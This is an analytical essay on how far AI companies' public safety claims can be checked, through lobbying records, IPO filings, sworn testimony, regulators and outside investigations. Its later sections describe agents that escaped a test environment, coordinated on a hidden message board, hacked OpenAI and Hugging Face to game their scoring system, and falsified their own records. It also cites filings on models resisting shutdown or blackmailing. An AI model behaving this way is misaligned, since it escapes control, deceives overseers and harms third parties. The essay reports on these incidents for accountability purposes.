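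OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft had changed a lot since. The company could also have changed its mind in the eight months between the paper and the Senate hearing, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. But Altman was still objecting in May 2023, when he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the law. He took this back within days.

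The two positions are logically compatible. Altman wanted licences for models more powerful than any then on sale, while the EU draft would have imposed duties on products OpenAI was already selling. A company that takes both positions is asking for strict rules later and light ones now. That may be the right policy if the real danger lies in future models, but calling for licences in 2023 also put almost no burden on OpenAI.

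California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, provided a more direct test. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have allowed the state to sue. OpenAI opposed it in a letter that August, arguing that the federal government should regulate such models and that the bill would slow innovation and drive companies out of the state. Google and Meta also opposed it. Musk, who competes with all three, supported it. Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI employee, William Saunders, complained that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it when it was actually proposed.

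Anthropic took a position in between. In July it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, including by removing the state's power to punish poor safety practices before a catastrophe had occurred or become imminent. Legislators accepted much of what it wanted. In August Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but he did not formally endorse it. Newsom vetoed it in September.

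*Artificial Guarantees*, a list compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, presents Anthropic as hypocritical for supporting "testing and auditing regimes" while lobbying against the testing and auditing in California's proposals. The tension is real, since Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had asked the Senate in 2023 for mandatory tests and audits. But the entry gives no date, exact quotation or company reply, so readers can't tell how much of the contradiction comes from ControlAI's summary. Anthropic said that nobody yet knew what good safety practice looked like, and that rigid rules could enforce the wrong one.

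The companies generally reply that one can favour regulation and oppose a particular bill. That is true, but a company could say the same about every bill. Outsiders can test its sincerity by checking whether it has described a law it would accept, and what it did when someone proposed such a law.

Anthropic does fairly well on this. It had said it preferred transparency rules to detailed requirements, and in September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and bans certain false statements about risk. But the endorsement required little of Anthropic, because it already published a framework. And according to Gallagher, shortly before the law took effect the company wrote a separate, less detailed document to comply with it, which left its more detailed policy voluntary. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,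 2026) set out principles for AI legislation that outsiders can compare with the company's letters on future bills.

OpenAI does worse. It objected to SB 1047 partly because it wanted federal rules instead, but in March 2025 it proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership that would protect companies from state laws. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. That request is reasonable for a company that faces overlapping regimes, but it would also have given California less to enforce. The Future of Life Institute advised both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

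Political donations are stronger evidence of a policy position than public statements are. In August 2025 Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political action committee that started with more than $100 million for the 2026 midterm elections. It favours a single national framework for AI and opposes what it calls a patchwork of state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees, which also favour lighter rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more AI regulation.

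The donations fit the companies' letters better than their speeches. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is not strictly evidence of OpenAI's policy. But he is the company's president, and in the November 2026 essay he joined Altman in calling for limits on superintelligence. His donation is consistent with that essay only if he wants the federal government to set those limits and expects the candidates he funded to vote for them.

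Anthropic's $20 million donation matches its public statements, though the sum is small for a company that later raised $81.3 billion from investors. The donation may also have had a commercial motive. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would hold back smaller rivals. SB 53 weakens that accusation because it places its heaviest duties only on large developers, but Anthropic would still gain from rules that force its largest competitors to pay for precautions it already takes.

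## Statements that carry a penalty for lying

Chief executives seldom face penalties for wrong forecasts, and a company accused of breaking its own safety policy usually gets to interpret that policy. But US law does penalize false statements in a few settings. The rules differ in what they punish and in how much an accuser has to prove.

| Setting | What the law punishes | Must the accuser prove intent? | Who can bring a case |
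|---|---|---|---|
| Share prospectus | Material misstatements and misleading omissions | Not against the company | Investors and the SEC |
| Testimony under oath | Answers the witness knows to be false | Yes | Prosecutors |
| Claims to consumers | Material claims likely to mislead a reasonable person | No | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and, under similar laws, the states |
| Statements about catastrophic risk from AI (California's SB 53) | Materially false or misleading statements | No, but reasonable statements in good faith are exempt | California's attorney general |

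### What a company risks when it sells shares

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file an S-1, a registration document that includes the prospectus for investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the document contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect, or left out a fact they needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. The directors, the executives who sign the document and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care, so the banks' lawyers ask for evidence behind factual claims before the company files.

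A false statement in an IPO filing can expose a company to billions of dollars in claims. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026). If the price fell to $60 because a false statement in the filing came to light, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in all. Anyone who wilfully files a false statement also risks up to five years in prison.

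A 1995 law shields listed companies from many investor lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts, if they add meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Congress excluded first public offerings, where investors know least about the company. A company going public has to rely on an older principle that courts generally won't find a forecast misleading if it comes with specific warnings. The safest approach is to warn investors about everything that might go wrong. SEC rules discourage generic warnings, but investors don't sue a company for warning about a risk that never materialised.

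A listed risk is therefore weak evidence of what executives believe. Suppose 99% of AI companies whose leaders fear a catastrophe would list it, and so would 95% of those whose leaders don't. Listing it would then multiply the odds that the leaders are afraid by only about 1.04 (0.99 / 0.95). The 95% is probably too low for Anthropic, because Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An investor could have complained if the company had left the subject out.

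A statement of present fact is much stronger evidence. If a company writes that it owes a supplier a certain sum, the contract can prove it wrong. Some risk factors contain such facts, and courts have let investors sue companies for describing something as a mere possibility when it had already happened. Sentences that begin "we believe" fall in between. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can still mislead if the company hides facts that undermine it.

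### Anthropic's 335 pages

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1, and it published the S-1 on October 26. During this kind of review, SEC staff can ask a company to clarify its accounts or substantiate its claims, as National Law Review explains in *Anthropic's S-1*. The drafts also become public, so outsiders can see how the text changed, which they can almost never do with a blog post or a system card. They still have to guess why it changed, because a company makes some edits in response to the SEC and others because its business or its views have changed.

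Anthropic's IPO filing has 335 pages, 93 of them on risk. The company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might "resist shutdown" or attempt blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. For the reasons above, these warnings alone reveal little about what the company's leaders believe.

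Before Anthropic's IPO filing, the website The State of AI argued that the company had risked unusually little by discussing existential risk, and that this would change once it had to describe that risk in a document signed by its officers and directors. Signing does make it riskier to understate the danger, but no riskier to repeat a warning. The earlier warnings already carried some legal risk. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). If a model did serious harm, the victims' lawyers could cite Amodei's own words to show that the company had foreseen it.

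The more informative passages describe what is already happening. Nolan reports that Anthropic said its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". This is awkward to tell business customers, who buy Claude partly because Anthropic has a reputation for safety.

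Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". By his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats making AI follow human intentions as a fairly ordinary engineering problem. He thinks it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

The wording partly supports him. In the sentence about existential risk, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the danger arises if AI systems "were misused, replicated, weaponized", with no indication of who would do these things. In September, Amodei had warned much more bluntly that AI-led swarms might be able to seize control of the internet in six to 12 months. The filing lists "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" as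 the consequences if models develop too quickly for adequate safety measures.

One reasonable objection is that a prospectus has its own conventions. SEC rules require a company to describe what makes its shares risky, so every harm appears as a cost to shareholders. Chakravorti, a business school dean, criticises the filing for this focus, which leaves out the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are also common.

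These conventions explain the business vocabulary better than the brevity. Anthropic had room to say more in 93 pages, and securities law punishes a company more readily for understating a danger than for overstating it. But the law deters understatement least for the worst outcome, since nobody could sue after it. Mowshowitz is probably right about the emphasis, which differs from that of Amodei's essays, but the difference is poor evidence that Anthropic's leaders are less worried than they say. They were expressing much stronger fears in public that same autumn, and investors could read those statements too.

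### Control and spending

The S-1 is a much better guide to who controls Anthropic. Mowshowitz describes five classes of share. The public buys ordinary voting shares, while Google and Amazon hold shares that carry no vote until they sell them. The founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of ordinary votes. Another class lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect its directors, and the last gives employees votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

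When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that the trustees would eventually elect a majority of the board and that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Both statements match the filing, in which the Trust elects most of the directors but the founders and employees can together overrule it. But the announcement did not describe a controlling share for the founders, so a reader who relied on it would underestimate their power.

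Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks set up for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trustees a role in outside safety reviews, which is some evidence against that view. But Anthropic can rewrite that policy at any time, whereas the trustees' right to elect directors is part of the company's legal structure.

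Anthropic left the table of its contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the October filing. On November 2 it filled in a total of $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review, and estimated a further $150–175 billion in possible payments outside the table. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* put its revenue at an annual rate of $81 billion at the end of October, so the obligations equal about 11 years of sales at that rate. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the computing power. These figures show how much growth the company is counting on more clearly than an essay could, though it could also use the computers for safety research.

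The business plan is part fact and part forecast. Mowshowitz says its core is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. According to CBS News, Anthropic also warned investors that models could pass their flaws on to their successors in ways that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". A company would take a large legal risk by describing a plan to investors that it didn't have, so the description is good evidence of what Anthropic intends, but weaker evidence that the plan will work.

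### SpaceX and OpenAI

Risk factors take up 38 of the more than 250 pages in the filing by SpaceX, which owns the former xAI. That is at most 15%, compared with 28% of Anthropic's filing, even though SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite network. Anthropic may be more concerned about AI, or its lawyers may just be more cautious, and readers can't tell which from page counts.

SpaceX told investors that the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode of its chatbot, Grok, present heightened risks, including nonconsensual imagery and deceptive outputs, and might attract regulators' attention. This warning is unusually specific, and it tells us more than a general warning about AI would because it names features that SpaceX chose to sell. The company would struggle to claim later that it didn't know about the danger.

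OpenAI's filing is not public yet. The company submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, according to Saini and Wang in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, and Altman said in September that it would not go public this year because of concerns about AI safety. Other companies delayed their listings that autumn because markets were volatile, so OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to wait. In mid-November, The Business Times reported that the company was expected to list as early as 2027. OpenAI must publish the S-1 at least 15 days before it starts formally pitching to investors, and readers can then compare its account of danger and control with Anthropic's, section by section.

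### Under oath in New York

Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath to the New York City Council on October 5, 2026, the same day as Coxon. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said Meta had agreed to take part but the other three came only after the council threatened to subpoena them (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’*, 2026). The council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, which sent nobody, dpa-AFX (2026) reported.

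Menin asked each witness to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe AI could cause. KSAT reported that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered, "I don't know". She added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those levels was "remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best" and concluded that none of the four companies could put a number on the risk.

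Senior people at these companies have given numbers elsewhere. Amodei's 10–25% is well known, and Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% only a month before the hearing. In September, Altman called a 10% risk of extinction "unacceptable", without saying that this was his own estimate. The contrast doesn't show that the witnesses were hiding anything, because nobody has an accepted method for calculating such a figure, and an employee may reasonably decline to repeat the chief executive's guess under oath.

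A company can also limit what its testimony reveals by sending a witness who doesn't know the answers. For the hearing described in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, while OpenAI, Google and Meta sent people who work on policy. A policy specialist who says "I don't know" about a technical risk is probably telling the truth.

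An oath discourages lies much better than it discourages evasion. To convict a witness of perjury, prosecutors must show that the witness knew the answer was false, and this requirement was the obstacle in the tobacco case. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that the federal perjury law does not cover an answer that is literally true but misleading. Sworn testimony is therefore most useful when the questioner asks for a specific fact and insists on an answer, as Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers could do over several weeks of trial. Witnesses can evade questions far more easily at a council hearing with four companies on one panel.

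Outsiders can check one of Dwyer's statements against OpenAI's later conduct. Dwyer said the company should not train a model unless it can make "an extremely strong case" for keeping it under human control. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment less than three months earlier. The statement could not be perjury even if OpenAI falls short, because it described what the company should do.

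### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand documents that a city council would struggle to get. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the commission wants records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and documents on privacy. It also plans to make top executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas.

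By asking for marketing and incident records together, the commission can compare what a company told its customers with what its own staff had recorded. It needs to prove only that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, not that the company intended to mislead. The public may see little of the evidence, though, because federal law keeps most material from such demands confidential unless the commission brings a case, and an investigation can end without one. A first-time violator usually receives an order to stop and is fined only if it disobeys.

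A subpoena is not evidence of wrongdoing, and this one comes from an administration in open conflict with Anthropic. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which had accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems a week before the subpoenas and announced that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately. In August a federal judge had found that the government retaliated against Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute. But OpenAI received the same kind of demand, and agents from both companies had been involved in incidents that summer, so the commission had an ordinary reason to ask.

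### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53 is the only one of these laws written specifically for AI. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk (*California SB 53 September 2025*, published by AGORA, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

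The ban is narrow. A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include AI helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The ban wouldn't cover a false claim about how chatbots affect teenagers' mental health. It also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects an executive who trusted a faulty test and possibly one who didn't ask enough questions.

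Only the state's attorney general can sue, and late amendments cut the maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $1 million every eight minutes. SB 53's penalties apply only to larger developers, so a smaller one that breaks the ban faces no fine under the law. The largest companies would probably care more about the embarrassment of a court finding against them than about the fine.

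SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model. The developer may black out trade secrets or security details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so investigators could later compare the published and full versions. The state also receives assessments of models that companies use only internally, but these are exempt from California's public records law. Outsiders will see only anonymised summaries of safety incidents, starting in 2027.

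A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to stop talking about catastrophic risk, since silence is safer than a statement a court might call misleading. That is plausible for minor remarks in interviews, but Amodei and Altman both spoke at length about catastrophe in the law's first year, and the required reports make complete silence impossible. A more serious criticism comes from *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, which points out that nobody checks compliance systematically. The attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion.

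No one seems to have been penalized under the ban so far. The nearest thing is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face. Its title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those laws are more useful to him in some ways, because he wants a judge to change how OpenAI operates and take away any profits from what he calls its risky practices, while SB 53 offers only a capped fine.

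The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. If that is right, the assurances were inaccurate. Whether they were also insincere depends on whether the people who gave them had seen the signs, which the phrase "ignored or missed" leaves open.

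OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated, complaining that it answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested either account. If the case reaches discovery, the state could compare OpenAI's assurances with its monitoring records from the weeks before the attack.

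## Letting outsiders look inside

Courts and prosecutors can force a company to open its records, but usually long after the event. A company can also invite outsiders to look inside, as OpenAI did in late July 2026, while it was still working out how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face. Four weeks later, OpenAI and two outside organisations published separate findings on the same day, so anyone can compare them.

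### What an examination needs

In 2020 Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, and several dozen co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which set out the idea behind most later proposals. The paper called for developers to make *verifiable claims*, which outsiders can check against evidence. For example, "We delete chat logs after 30 days" is verifiable if somebody can inspect the servers. Brundage and his co-authors thought published principles were not enough to earn trust, and they proposed measures including third-party audits, payments to people who find flaws, and a shared record of AI incidents. Brundage has since left OpenAI and founded an institute that promotes third-party audits.

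How much an audit can reveal depends on its terms. Examiners need access to the raw records and the staff who understand them, because if they get only a summary, the company is still the only party that has seen the evidence. They need to choose their own questions, or the company can pick the ones it will pass. They also need enough time to notice that something is missing and go back for it, and the right to publish without the company's approval. Because companies have legitimate secrets, such as details that would help a hacker, both sides need to agree in advance on what the company may remove from the report and whether the examiners may tell readers that something important was removed.

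Evaluators used to work on much weaker terms. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements, and that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether a malicious user could make its gpt-oss-120b model dangerous by retraining it. According to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review*, the scope was deliberately narrow, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication.

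Outsiders also tended to test only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which originated much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about how the company oversees the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and what staff do when an alarm goes off.

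### The promise of a desk inside

In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would take in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on September 12. Within a week more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that welcomed these pledges and similar calls from Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The signatories wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on what they find. They also wanted each company to embed several organisations and let them disagree in public.

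Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) goes into more detail about what embedded evaluators should do. It proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that the evaluators try to verify or refute them and publish the result. Brundage and his co-authors had a similar idea six years earlier.

The companies' joint commitment is weaker. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could satisfy that wording with one small contract, without giving the evaluator the same access as an employee.

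OpenAI presented its November agreements with four assessors as fulfilling the White House commitments. Mowshowitz thought the choice of assessors was good, but pointed out in thezvi that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

Other companies have opened up to some extent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI, took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. In October, METR published an outside review of one section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release, an idea Hassabis proposed in July (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

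Nobody has settled who should pay outside evaluators. Most are small nonprofits, and CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that their funding, their access and whom they should report to were still open questions. Taking money from the company it evaluates gives an evaluator a reason to please that company, but without the money it may not be able to afford the staff it needs.

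### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. It said they had escaped their test environment during an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym and broken into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. OpenAI called these findings preliminary. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Brockman avoided journalists' questions about the attack on July 23, and that a spokesperson then promised a technical report without giving a date.

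On August 5, two OpenAI employees gave more details at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They said agents had been leaving each other notes on an improvised message board since May. The agents had also broken into some of OpenAI's own systems and caused an outage a few days before the attack. OpenAI believed at the time that it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that companies usually disclose such things in a written report.

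OpenAI published that report on August 26, with a summary for general readers. METR and Redwood Research published theirs the same day. The table compares the accounts.

| | OpenAI, July 21 | OpenAI, August 5 | OpenAI, August 26 | Outside investigators, August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents involved | No number | Multiple copies of a model | An "amorphous collective" | About 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
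| Start of the activity | No date | May | May | Nothing before June 26 was in scope |
| First warning to staff | No date | Early July | Late May | Out of scope |
| What the agents were looking for | Test solutions | Information for tasks they could not solve | Solutions, and a way to satisfy the scoring system | Mainly how the scoring system worked |

The third row matters most for judging OpenAI's conduct, because each new account gave an earlier date for the first known warning. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that around late May an internal team had noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the outage OpenAI took the affected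 system offline, repaired it, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. By July 8 the agents had built a new board, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

So OpenAI's first account, published on July 21, did not mention warnings that some of its employees already knew about. The people who wrote the post may not have known about them. According to OpenAI, even the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board or did not grasp its significance. If so, this was an ordinary failure of communication inside a company, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for it.

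Other statements from July were accurate but easy to misread. OpenAI wrote in its first post that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team had received an alert on July 19, but it concerned OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected it to Hugging Face only on July 20, when they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them. OpenAI did say in the same post that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its side.

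On July 28 OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that on July 19 a different unreleased model had regained control of some of OpenAI's own systems. That model was from the same family as OpenAI's next product, Astra, though OpenAI says the two are distinct. The July 28 statement was true because it covered only Hugging Face, but anyone who took it as reassurance about Astra would have wanted to know about the July 19 incident.

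The two documents that OpenAI published on August 26 also differ by a word. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary for general readers, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, it wrote that they "could have". The first wording would be more useful to an attorney general suing over missed warnings.

### What the outside investigators added

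OpenAI's July post referred to "a combination" of models, and in places just "the model", so readers could easily have pictured one or two programs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They divided up the work, gave each other assignments and sometimes persuaded others to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. Before the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack.

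METR and Redwood also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. This corrected the common view, which OpenAI had also stated, that the agents wanted the solutions to the test. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the effort was pointless. The agents' motive matters for safety because a model that tries to hide its cheating is a worse problem than one that only looks up the answers.

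The two sides also chose different examples. OpenAI's summary quotes several agents that refused to take part, and one that called the attack "clearly unethical". METR and Redwood mention one agent that stayed out, and conclude that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Of the roughly 1,300 agents whose records they examined, between three and six considered alerting a human, and none did. Both accounts can be accurate, but someone who read only OpenAI's would think better of its models.

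Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. METR and Redwood described these instructions and found that they clearly limited how agents were allowed to solve each task, which counts against any suggestion that the agents were only following instructions. Hugging Face had also published a technical account in July, which gives outsiders a third source that OpenAI does not control. Both that account and METR and Redwood's records give July 13 as the date the agents lost access.

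### The terms of the investigation

METR sent two people and Redwood sent one. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits of about two days each. OpenAI had originally offered only the first visit. Before they started, the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The formal scope ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records dated from the last week of that period.

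The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how OpenAI handled its own investigation. They could not run the model responsible for about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had made unavailable even to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. OpenAI was helpful when they asked and provided unredacted records of the agents' reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth.

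The extra visits turned out to be essential. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 *transcripts*, the records of what individual agents did and wrote, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators wanted to know how much was missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board, found that 15 were about the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them:

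share of the attack covered ≈ 3 authors found / 15 messages = 20%

OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set of messages, which it had found with a simple search they could verify. This time they could tell who wrote 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI picked the first transcripts to mislead anyone, but a report based on them alone would have missed most of the attack. The investigators learned only on the last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions that the agents had disguised. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests, though they acknowledge they could have missed subtler ones.

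Three people had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The AI agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the transcripts had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the AI summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR and Redwood warn that they could not rule out deliberate deception by the model they used. They checked what they could by hand, and say they are less sure of their findings than they would be for a simpler incident.

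The figures for the scale of the attack seem fairly reliable, because they come from counting and the investigators tested how complete their data was. Their conclusions about what the agents were trying to do depend more on the AI summaries, so they deserve more caution.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it commented on drafts four times in August. The investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI also limited them to 30 word-for-word quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. But they could say whether the redactions mattered, and they wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". That is a strong assurance, since a false one would badly damage METR's reputation. But it doesn't cover information the investigators never saw.

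### Precedent or publicity

Some readers thought the terms were unacceptable. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, and asked why no outsider had investigated the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Another wrote that "this cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite METR next time. That commenter wanted investigators to have the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which examines air crashes whether or not the airline agrees. Others replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice, and that a limited outside report was much better than none.

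METR and Redwood took the second view. They wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents, and thanked OpenAI for bringing them in while its own inquiry was still under way. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from doing the same had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

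The critics are right that the investigation was not fully independent. The investigators lacked full editorial control by the standard the evaluators' open letter set three weeks later. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also depends on OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back, and on people inside the company who are willing to talk to it. In October OpenAI dismissed Korbak, its main technical contact with METR.

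But the report is hard to dismiss as publicity. It made the attack look much bigger than OpenAI had described and made OpenAI's models look more deceptive, and OpenAI allowed both findings to be published. METR's criticisms of OpenAI are more informative than its praise, since an evaluator that wants to be invited back has little reason to exaggerate a company's failings. It may have reason to leave some out, though, so the absence of a criticism is only weak evidence that there was nothing to criticise.

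### What the logs leave out

All seven of the investigators' questions were about the models: which ones took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. Almost everything known about the human decisions comes from OpenAI's own account. No outsider has established why the staff on call let the test continue on June 27, or who decided to resume testing on July 7 and what they knew.

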